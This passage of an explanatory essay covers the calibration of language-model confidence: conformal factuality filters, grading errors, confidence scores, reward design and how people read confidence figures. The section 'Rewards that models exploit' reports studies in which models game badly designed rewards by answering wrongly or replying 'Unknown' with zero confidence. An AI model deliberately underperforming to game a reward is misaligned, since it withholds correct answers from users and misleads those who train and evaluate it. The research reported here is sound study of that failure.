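|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 63% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 36% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 11% |

The filter met its targets. At the 95 per cent target, 2 or 3 questions in 100 received an answer with an unsupported claim, compared with 35 without the filter. But the number that received a fully supported answer fell from 65 to about 15, and the filter may have removed the claim that answered the question from some of those 15. TriviaQA was easier. At the same target, the filter left at least part of the answer for 51 per cent of its questions, and 96 per cent of those answers were fully supported.

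Rehman and Yeh's score probably contributed to the losses. It measures how closely a claim resembles a passage the agent found, and how closely that passage matches the search. But a false claim can closely resemble a passage that contradicts it, as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" resembles "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

The 95 per cent target counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports a more extreme case. With the older GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, 96 per cent of the outputs passed as fully supported at the 95 per cent target. Fewer than 10 per cent of the outputs contained any claims, and on average only 72 per cent of those were fully supported. A company could truthfully advertise the 96 per cent figure even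 though more than a quarter of the non-empty answers its users received would contain an unsupported claim.

Reporting more figures is part of the remedy. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how many outputs keep at least one claim, how many of those are free of errors, and whether what remains is enough to answer the question. Fuller answers, however, require a score that better separates true claims from false ones, and getting one doesn't always take a bigger model. Chen and colleagues found that a small program trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as large language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

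Filtered text also reads badly. A language model can rewrite the surviving claims as prose, but it may add new false claims, as *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out. That paper proposes calibrating how the model samples whole answers, so that they don't need filtering afterwards. Filtering can also break a chain of reasoning, because a correct fifth step is useless if the fourth has been removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining steps to be coherent as well as true, which makes the filter more complicated.

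### A rare group inside a sound average

Suppose a clinic gives patients filtered answers to medical questions, with a target error rate of 10 per cent. An error is an answer that still contains a false claim. Of the questions, 95 per cent come from patients with common conditions and 5 per cent from patients with a rare disease. The error rates are 8 per cent for the first group and 48 per cent for the second. The overall rate is

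$$0.95 \times 8\% + 0.05 \times 48\% = 10\%,$$

so the clinic meets its target exactly, but a patient with the rare disease gets a false claim almost every other time. The guarantee covers the average question, and calibrated confidence can hide a badly served group in the same way.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences in practice. The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 12B write 300 long answers on each of eight topics, and calibrated one cut-off for all topics so that 80 per cent of the filtered answers would be free of errors. The average over the topics was 80 per cent, but the figure was 88 per cent for films and only 65 per cent for artworks.

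The simplest fix is to set a separate cut-off for each group, which brought every topic to between 79 and 81 per cent. The clinic would have to know which group each patient belongs to and have graded answers from every group. If it collected these as questions came in, it would need about 2,000 questions to get 99 graded answers from patients with the rare disease.

Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method does not use group labels. Instead, a small neural network learns from some of the calibration data how strict the filter should be for each question. This raised the figure for artworks to 81 per cent and kept every topic between 77 and 82 per cent, although the results varied more across random divisions of the data.

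Both the single cut-off and the adaptive one removed about 81 per cent of the *correct* claims, even with a target of only 80 per cent. The answers were long, and an answer that makes more claims is more likely to include a false one. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee, such as that nine-tenths of the remaining claims are true, but found that it preserved few additional correct claims.

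No repair of this kind can guarantee an error rate for each individual patient. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about methods that predict a range for a number, such as a patient's blood pressure. If cases can vary continuously, as people's ages and weights do, a method that kept its error rate for every individual case without any assumptions about the data would have to give ranges that are infinitely long on average. The calibration data never contain this exact patient, so a method that assumes nothing about how similar patients' outcomes are related can't rule out any value. Researchers can do better by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as that assumption.

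The 90 per cent success rate is also an average over different sets of calibration questions. If many clinics each calibrated on their own 99 questions, their success rates would average 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A clinic could easily have a rate of 86 per cent without knowing it. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 questions, which usually keeps the rate between 88 and 92 per cent but requires ten times as much grading.

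### When the patients change

Now suppose the clinic becomes a regional centre for the rare disease, and these patients' share of the questions rises from 5 to 40 per cent. The overall error rate becomes

$$0.60 \times 8\% + 0.40 \times 48\% = 24\%.$$

The model and the cut-off haven't changed, but the guarantee no longer applies because the new questions don't resemble the calibration questions.

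If the clinic knows the new mix of patients, it can reweight its old data. The share of patients with the rare disease has grown from 5 to 40 per cent, so each graded question from that group counts 8 times and each of the others counts 0.63 times. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the clinic has 100 graded questions, 5 of them about the rare disease. The standard formula for effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of a question, and it gives only about 28 for the reweighted data. Reweighting also assumes that the right answers have stayed the same. If doctors change the recommended treatment, the clinic has to grade new answers.

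When conditions change slowly, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest giving recent questions more weight, for example by reducing each question's weight by 1 per cent whenever a newer one arrives. The guarantee then weakens only in proportion to how much conditions have shifted. But with a 1 per cent reduction, the effective sample never exceeds about 200 questions, however many the clinic grades.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that keeps adjusting the rule for abstaining as partial feedback arrives, even if the feedback comes from an adversary. Its guarantee applies over the long run and includes an allowance for error. The allowance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

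The model, like the patients, can change between calibration and use. When Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs without false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more outputs empty. With too few, the share stayed far below the target, and in practice nobody knows the right number in advance.

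Even a change of settings can invalidate the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on the same kinds of question, but changed the temperature or the precision with which a computer stores the model's numbers. A test with the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the answers were after the change. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would therefore have to recalibrate it each time with newly graded answers.

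### Mistakes in the grading

A conformal guarantee concerns what the grader accepts, which may differ from what is true. Mohri and Hashimoto state that their theorem holds for any grader, whether an expert or an automatic fact-checker. If a grader misses half of all errors and never rejects a correct answer, a measured error rate of 10 per cent means a true error rate of 20 per cent.

Random grading errors do less harm, because they usually make a good model look worse than it is. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a grader reverses a tenth of the verdicts at random, about 140 answers will seem wrong, and the method will choose a stricter cut-off. In *SCOPE* (2026), a study of language models that judge which of two responses is better, the true error rate stayed below its 10 per cent target with up to 20 per cent of the calibration labels randomly wrong. But a stricter cut-off also means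 the system answers fewer questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), reversing 10 per cent of the labels cut the share of questions answered from 85 to 8.5 per cent.

A grader that shares the model's misconceptions is more dangerous, because it accepts the errors that the filter is supposed to catch. Rehman and Yeh had each model check its own claims, although the model could see a reference answer and the retrieved passages. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader and compared its verdicts with people's on 40 claims. The verdicts mostly agreed, and GPT-4o erred mainly by being too strict, but 40 claims are too few to rule out a weakness on a particular topic.

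Careful grading by people is the most direct fix, but it is slow. Mohri and Hashimoto did their own grading after finding extensive errors in earlier work by paid crowd-workers. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) offers a faster correction that estimates what the cut-off would have been with perfect labels. It requires knowing how often the grader errs. It also assumes that, among cases with the same true label, the grader is no more likely to err on hard cases than on easy ones, which is a strong assumption when the grader is a language model.

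## How models express confidence and what people make of it

Calibration tests, confidence thresholds and conformal filters all need a confidence score for each answer, but a chatbot's answer normally comes without one. There are four common ways to obtain a score, and they can give different scores for the same answer.

| Source of the score | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write this text | Access to the probabilities |
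| P(True) | How likely the model is to label the answer "True" | A second question and access to the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is | A request for it |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly | Several answers and a program to group them |

### Token probabilities

Scores based on token probabilities take the least extra computation, because the model computes those probabilities anyway. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines a common version as the average of the logarithms of the answer's token probabilities. In the earlier birthday example, the three tokens of "03-07" had probabilities of 0.06, 0.98 and 0.11. Their average logarithm corresponds to about 19 per cent per token, while a blind guess at the whole date is right only 0.27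 per cent of the time. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. But the hyphen, which was almost certain to come next, raises the score without making the date any more likely to be true.

Token probabilities measure a model's confidence best when each possible answer is a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models' probabilities for the letters closely matched how often those options were right. The researchers would not expect such a close match if the models had to write an answer without being given options, because the probability of one answer would then be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

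The probability of an answer can also be misleading when a model reasons in writing first. Once the reasoning has settled on Canberra, the model is almost certain to answer "Canberra", however weak the reasoning was. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), most deployed models do not reveal these probabilities to users anyway.

### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by asking a second question. They showed the model its proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. The score is

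$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}.$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, the score is 0.60 divided by their sum, or 0.75. The verdict has only two options, so the many ways of wording the answer no longer matter.

Kadavath and colleagues found that the scores models gave their own answers were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. They also found that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Showing the model several of its other answers to the question before it judged one improved the scores. But a model that learned a false claim in training may also rate that claim as true.

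The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. A typical prompt, given in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), contains the question, the model's answer, and an instruction to score its confidence from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number as text, so it isn't guaranteed to match the probabilities behind the answer.

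*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, using four models that did not reason before answering. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.68 for stated numbers and 0.53 to 0.65 for phrases from a ten-step scale. On one of the tests, Google's Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98 per cent of its answers, so the number was almost useless for telling which were right.

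Stated confidence is sometimes the better measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which stated scores were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, and a 2024 study in which token probabilities were better for less common questions. It shows that the ranking of these methods can change with how researchers compare them, even for the same answers. A developer therefore has to test the methods on the intended model and questions.

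### Agreement among repeated answers

The fourth method has the model answer the same question several times and measures how far the answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use ten answers. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. If a share $p_g$ of the answers falls into group $g$, the semantic entropy is

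$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g.$$

Suppose a model names the host of the first modern Olympics ten times. Seven answers mean Athens, two mean Paris and one means Olympia. The entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80.$$

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers agreed, and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if all ten meant different things. The program must group answers by meaning because, if it compared exact wording, ten differently worded answers would give an entropy of 2.30 even if they all meant Athens.

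DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which gives the highest possible entropy for three answers, $\ln 3$ or about 1.10. A user who asked only once would have seen a single date, stated confidently.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models were open and are now old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller today. A version that only counts answers, as in the Olympics example, did about as well as one that also used token probabilities, so the method works for chatbots that don't provide those probabilities.

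For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the program measured how well the new answers agreed with the claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. If a model answers ten times that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if it answered Canberra ten times. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 randomly drawn answers all match its meaning. Drawing more answers doesn't help, because they all come from the same model. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets arbitrary errors and cannot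 guarantee that an answer is true.

Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the question. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so someone must check how often answers with similar entropy were right before turning an entropy of 0.80 into a statement such as "70 per cent likely to be right".

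### Rewarding honest confidence

Since stated confidence is text, training can change it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an early attempt in 2022, when researchers trained GPT-3 to add a probability to each answer, using the model's actual accuracy on groups of similar questions as the target. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the answer and the confidence together, but a badly chosen reward has a strange effect.

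Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. Suppose the only reward is the negative Brier loss, $-(q-c)^2$, which is at most zero. A model that states 60 per cent confidence in an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right receives an average reward of $-0.24$. A model that deliberately answers every question wrongly and states 0 per cent confidence receives the maximum reward of zero.

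Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove this incentive by adding one point for a right answer:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.09, and "banana", which has no chance, earns 0.

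Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For some questions, they removed paragraphs the model needed, so that it would often have reason to be unsure. The table also gives averages for six other tests.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
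|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward made the model almost perfectly calibrated on the familiar kind of question, with very little loss of accuracy. On the other tests, its stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, less than half the error of the model rewarded only for right answers. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

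The improvement comes mostly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

### Rewards that models exploit

If Damani and colleagues' formula counted the Brier loss twice, the best average reward would be $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50 per cent. The model would then do better on these hard questions by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0 per cent confidence. If the logarithm of the confidence replaced the Brier loss, the same would happen whenever $p$ was below about 65 per cent.

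In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues checked in July 2026 whether models really learn to exploit such rewards. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B was right on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answers and Brier loss | 63% | 42% | 20% |
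| Right answers and double Brier loss | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Right answers and log loss | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier loss only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results closely match the theory. Rewarding only a low Brier loss destroyed the model's accuracy, and adding a point for right answers restored it. The two exploitable mixtures did proportionally the most damage on hard questions, where the model gains most by giving up. It sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

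The size of this effect depends on the data. Doubling the Brier loss made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems, but on another, DeepMath-103K, the model stopped giving right answers altogether. It replied "Unknown" even to easy problems, which the model rewarded only for right answers solved 53 per cent of the time. A cautious user might welcome some such replies, but not in place of answers to easy problems.

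Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. The link is a test in which the model states its confidence $q$ before an examiner draws a threshold $t$ at random. If $q$ is below $t$, the model scores 0, as if it had declined to answer. Otherwise a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$. A model that overstates its confidence has to answer at some thresholds where answering loses points on average, while one that understates it misses some where answering would gain points. If the examiner draws low thresholds more often than high ones, with density $2(1-t)$, the average score equals Damani and colleagues' reward.

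### Confidence and decisions

A model that states its confidence honestly should also act consistently with it. Kumaran tested this by having a model answer a question and state its confidence, without being told what would come next. Kumaran then showed the model its answer again and had it choose whether to pass the answer on to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

A model's stated confidence predicted whether it would give or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for confidence stated in phrases and 0.20 for numbers, but only 0.02 for token probabilities. This difference could arise if a model withholds every answer below some stated confidence, because its confidence would then predict the choice well even if it were only a rough estimate of whether the answer is right. So Kumaran removed the part of stated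 confidence that token probabilities could account for. What was left still predicted the choice, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a readiness to stand by an answer. A similar difference appeared in four models that reason before they answer.

For a user, "90 per cent sure" may therefore be a better guide to whether the model will keep to its answer than to whether the answer is true. Earlier work by Kumaran and colleagues also suggests this. After accounting for token probabilities, they found that stated confidence still helped to predict when models would abstain.

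A model that uses its confidence to decide whether to answer should also become more cautious as the penalty for errors rises. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, that a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure, but the models still answered almost everything. Their stated confidence rightly hardly changed, since a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect.

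The two studies are compatible because a model's stated confidence can help predict which answers it will withhold, even though the number it withholds barely changes with the penalty.

Wang and colleagues then had a simple program release an answer only when the model's stated confidence was high enough given the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this raised all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. However, all ten scores were still below zero, the score for declining every question. The models' stated confidence was also much too high. Gemini 3 Flash's, for example, averaged 89 per cent, with a calibration error of 0.50.

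### How people read a confidence figure

Even if a developer solves these problems and can show a calibrated 85 per cent beside an answer, the user still has to understand what the figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least once a week. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

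Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, and the researchers' survey of 1,000 American users in May 2025 covered habits instead. About 95 per cent said they checked some of a chatbot's answers but not all, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common methods. Yet 79 per cent considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice.

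In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about the care of a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons together with a cautious or confident sentence. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

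The confidence displays changed first impressions slightly. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people gave answers marked as high-confidence an average of 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. They also rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones, at 3.78 and 3.63. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start a drug at five times the correct dose.

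Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. A confidence figure is meant for people who don't yet know whether an answer is right, so the lack of a difference at that stage doesn't in itself count against the displays. Their small effect before people found out is more discouraging. But the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment can't show whether an accurate figure would help people spot errors.

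### What people think models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) compared people's confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o with the models' own confidence. The study measured the models' confidence using token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for short answers. People saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

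| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The model's probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but most of it did not reach the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated how often the model was right. Longer explanations made them more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

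The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more confidence. When the analysis included only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This analysis was a simulation from existing responses, so no participant used a chatbot whose phrases were consistently reliable.

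Matching the phrases to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but not their answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Steyvers and colleagues point out that the participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they could learn from a warning that an answer was doubtful but not which answer was better. A user who can search the web or ask a doctor could get more out of the same warning.

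### What people do

Ratings of trust can differ from behaviour, so experiments that record decisions are better evidence. In November 2026, Jones, Wong and colleagues reported four such experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. People answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how much people still relied on it.

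| Assistant's record | Persuaded people who had learned the right answers | Persuaded people who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who learned the right answer after each conversation came to rely much more on the good assistant than on the bad one, which was always wrong. People who didn't get that feedback did not learn to distrust the bad assistant. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants, at 38 and 48 per cent, as equally persuasive, so the bad one had no proven advantage. They chose hard questions (students in a trial run got 47 per cent right), and on easier ones people might notice a bad assistant without feedback, though people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

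People can also rely on AI too little. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants working alone got 37.0 per cent of the answers right. They then saw an AI's answers and learned that its past accuracy was about 76 per cent. Their own accuracy rose to only 49.8 per cent, and explanations from the AI did not raise it further. If the AI was equally accurate in this experiment, participants would have done far better by copying its answers.

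How uncertainty is displayed can also change people's behaviour in ways designers may not intend. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them find its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the display as a replacement for checking. In earlier research summarised by *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged answers instead made people accept fewer of the AI's recommendations, but did not make their decisions more accurate.

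### A correct figure, misread

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers at 85 per cent confidence and 850 are right, so the figure is perfectly calibrated. As in the earlier example, checking an answer takes one minute and an undetected error wastes 15 minutes. A reader who takes 85 per cent as the chance of being right expects to lose an average of 2.25 minutes per unchecked answer, so checks all 1,000, which takes 1,000 minutes. A reader who thinks the system has already verified its answers checks none and loses 2,250 minutes to the 150 errors. A third reader, who thinks that 85 per cent of each answer is accurate, looks for a mistake in every one, although 850 contain none.

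The chatbot has the same property in all three cases, but only the first reader's trust is warranted. The second reader relies on a check that never took place. That reader's trust also fails a test proposed by Jacovi and colleagues, which asks whether trust would change if the system became worse. If the chatbot were right on only 60 per cent of the answers it gives with 85 per cent confidence, a reader who never checks would still accept them all.

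## Is being right with high probability enough for trust?

Suppose a chatbot's answers given with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 times in 100, and its readers understand the figure. Pritchard argued in the journal *Synthese* in August 2026 that readers still should not trust the chatbot. Pritchard accepts that generative models are very probably right but denies that this makes them trustworthy.

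### The parachute and the lottery ticket

The argument has four premises:

1. Trusting a source involves relying on it.
2. Relying on a source of information is appropriate only if it could not easily be wrong.
3. A high probability of being right does not ensure this.
4. Generative models are usually right but could easily be wrong, because they are indifferent to the truth.

Pritchard concludes that generative models are untrustworthy. On this view, knowledge has the same requirement as trust, so people who believe something only because a model produced it do not know it, even if it is true.

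Philosophers call an outcome "safe" if it could not easily have failed to occur. This modal safety is unrelated to the field of AI safety. Someone watching television in a penthouse and someone dangling from its balcony may both be alive an hour later, but only the first person's survival was safe, because the second could easily have slipped and died.

Pritchard's main example is a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but nearly jams at every pull of the cord. Even when it opens, it could easily have stayed shut, so it isn't trustworthy. In *AI and Bullshit* (2026), Pritchard adds an alarm clock that works 99 per cent of the time but occasionally fails to ring for no apparent reason, so nobody should rely on it before an important interview.

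In the lottery case, a ticket holder concludes from the long odds that the ticket has lost. The belief is almost certainly true, but Pritchard denies that it is knowledge, because it would have been false if just a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know that the ticket lost, because newspapers take great care to print the right numbers. Pritchard asks anyone who doubts the difference to imagine a friend tearing up their ticket because of the odds alone.

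### Trusting a model as a person

Pritchard has a separate argument against trusting a model the way people trust one another. Informants who deserve that kind of trust must at least believe what they say. Liars fail this condition even when they tell the truth by mistake. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a creationist teacher who also fails it, teaching evolution well only because the job requires it. A pupil who had given up creationism because of these lessons would feel betrayed on learning that the teacher didn't believe them. According to Pritchard, a generative model imitates human thought without understanding the text it produces, so, like a thermometer and unlike a liar, it can neither believe nor disbelieve what it outputs.

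Pritchard acknowledges that not everyone accepts that models understand nothing. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe language models as increasingly functioning as agents that can pursue epistemic goals autonomously, which a thermometer cannot do. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that accepted theories of testimony commonly rule out speaking machines. If so, part of the disagreement is about how philosophers have defined an informant.

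The belief condition matters little to someone who only wants facts. Pritchard says that the creationist's pupils can and should rely on what they learn in class, so a source can be good without having the belief. The case against relying on chatbots has to come from the main argument.

### Weather forecasts and medical tests

To decide whether something could easily have gone wrong, philosophers compare the actual situation with possible ones that differ from it only slightly, which they call close possible worlds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives Pritchard's definition, in which a belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it would be true in most close worlds and in all of the very closest. Timothy Williamson, who also defends a safety condition, allows no error in any close world. Neither offers a way to measure closeness, and Williamson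 thinks that people cannot settle which worlds are close without already judging who knows what.

The second premise therefore rules out more or less depending on how close people judge a possible failure to be. A forecast of a dry morning may come true only because a shower passed two miles to the north. Yet one of Pritchard's examples of trust in objects is a golfer who trusts a weather app. If every possible failure were close, nobody could know anything about the future. Newspaper readers in 2009, for instance, could not have known that London would host the 2012 Olympics, because the British economy might have collapsed first. Pritchard replies that some failures are remote even though they could occur, such as a healthy person's sudden death from a heart attack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's intuitions differ about this case.

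Medical tests show what the premise gets right. Suppose a test gives the correct blood group for 999 patients in 1,000. If all the errors involve patients who recently had a transfusion, other patients could not easily get a wrong result, but any patient could if the errors occur because a busy laboratory sometimes swaps two labels. The overall error rate is the same, but patients without a recent transfusion have better reason to trust their results in the first case. Probability also explains this difference, because their chance of a wrong result is zero in the first case and 1 in 1,000 in the second.

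Under the second cause, the premise also implies that nobody should rely on the test, even to fill in a form where a mistake would do no harm. That is too strict, because the acceptable risk depends on how much harm an error would do, which premise 2 doesn't mention.

### Near misses

The third premise is true, since a probable outcome can still come close to failing. But the parachute example is a poor way to judge how much this matters, because one failure in 100 jumps is reason enough to refuse the parachute, whether or not any of the other jumps were near misses.

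Skydivers' use of a reserve parachute doesn't show whether they want a failure to be improbable or to be remote, in the sense that it could not easily happen. Pritchard says that they carry a reserve so that they could not easily end up without an open parachute, and not because the main one is unlikely to open. But someone who cared only about probability would carry one too, because if each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently of the other, both fail together once in 10,000. The reserve serves both aims in that case, and it may serve neither if one careless person packs both parachutes, since a double failure may then be neither remote nor very improbable.

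A fairer test compares two kinds of parachute with the same failure rate. The first kind nearly jams on every jump and jams on one in 100. The factory accidentally sews shut one in 100 of the second kind, and the rest open with a wide safety margin. A skydiver making a single jump with a new parachute they can't inspect has a 1 per cent chance of disaster with either kind, and no good reason to prefer the second. After one successful jump, the second kind is much better, because the skydiver now knows that their parachute is sound.

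Near misses are also evidence about what will happen when conditions change. A success rate of 99 per cent describes past jumps. If the parachute only just opened when it worked, it might fail half the time on damp days, while one that opened with plenty of time to spare would probably still work. Pritchard is therefore right that someone who knows only the success rate lacks important information, but that information is about the probability of failure on the next jump.

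The lottery is harder to explain in terms of probability. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the puzzle, only the person who reads the result in a newspaper knows that the ticket lost, not the person who reflects on the odds. The reader is also less likely to be wrong, although the encyclopedia claims the opposite because newspapers sometimes print errors. Suppose there are 10 million tickets and the newspaper misprints one result in 10,000. The person who reflects on the odds is wrong once in 10 million times. The reader who sees that the ticket lost is wrong only if it won and the newspaper misprinted the numbers, which happens about once in 100 billion times.

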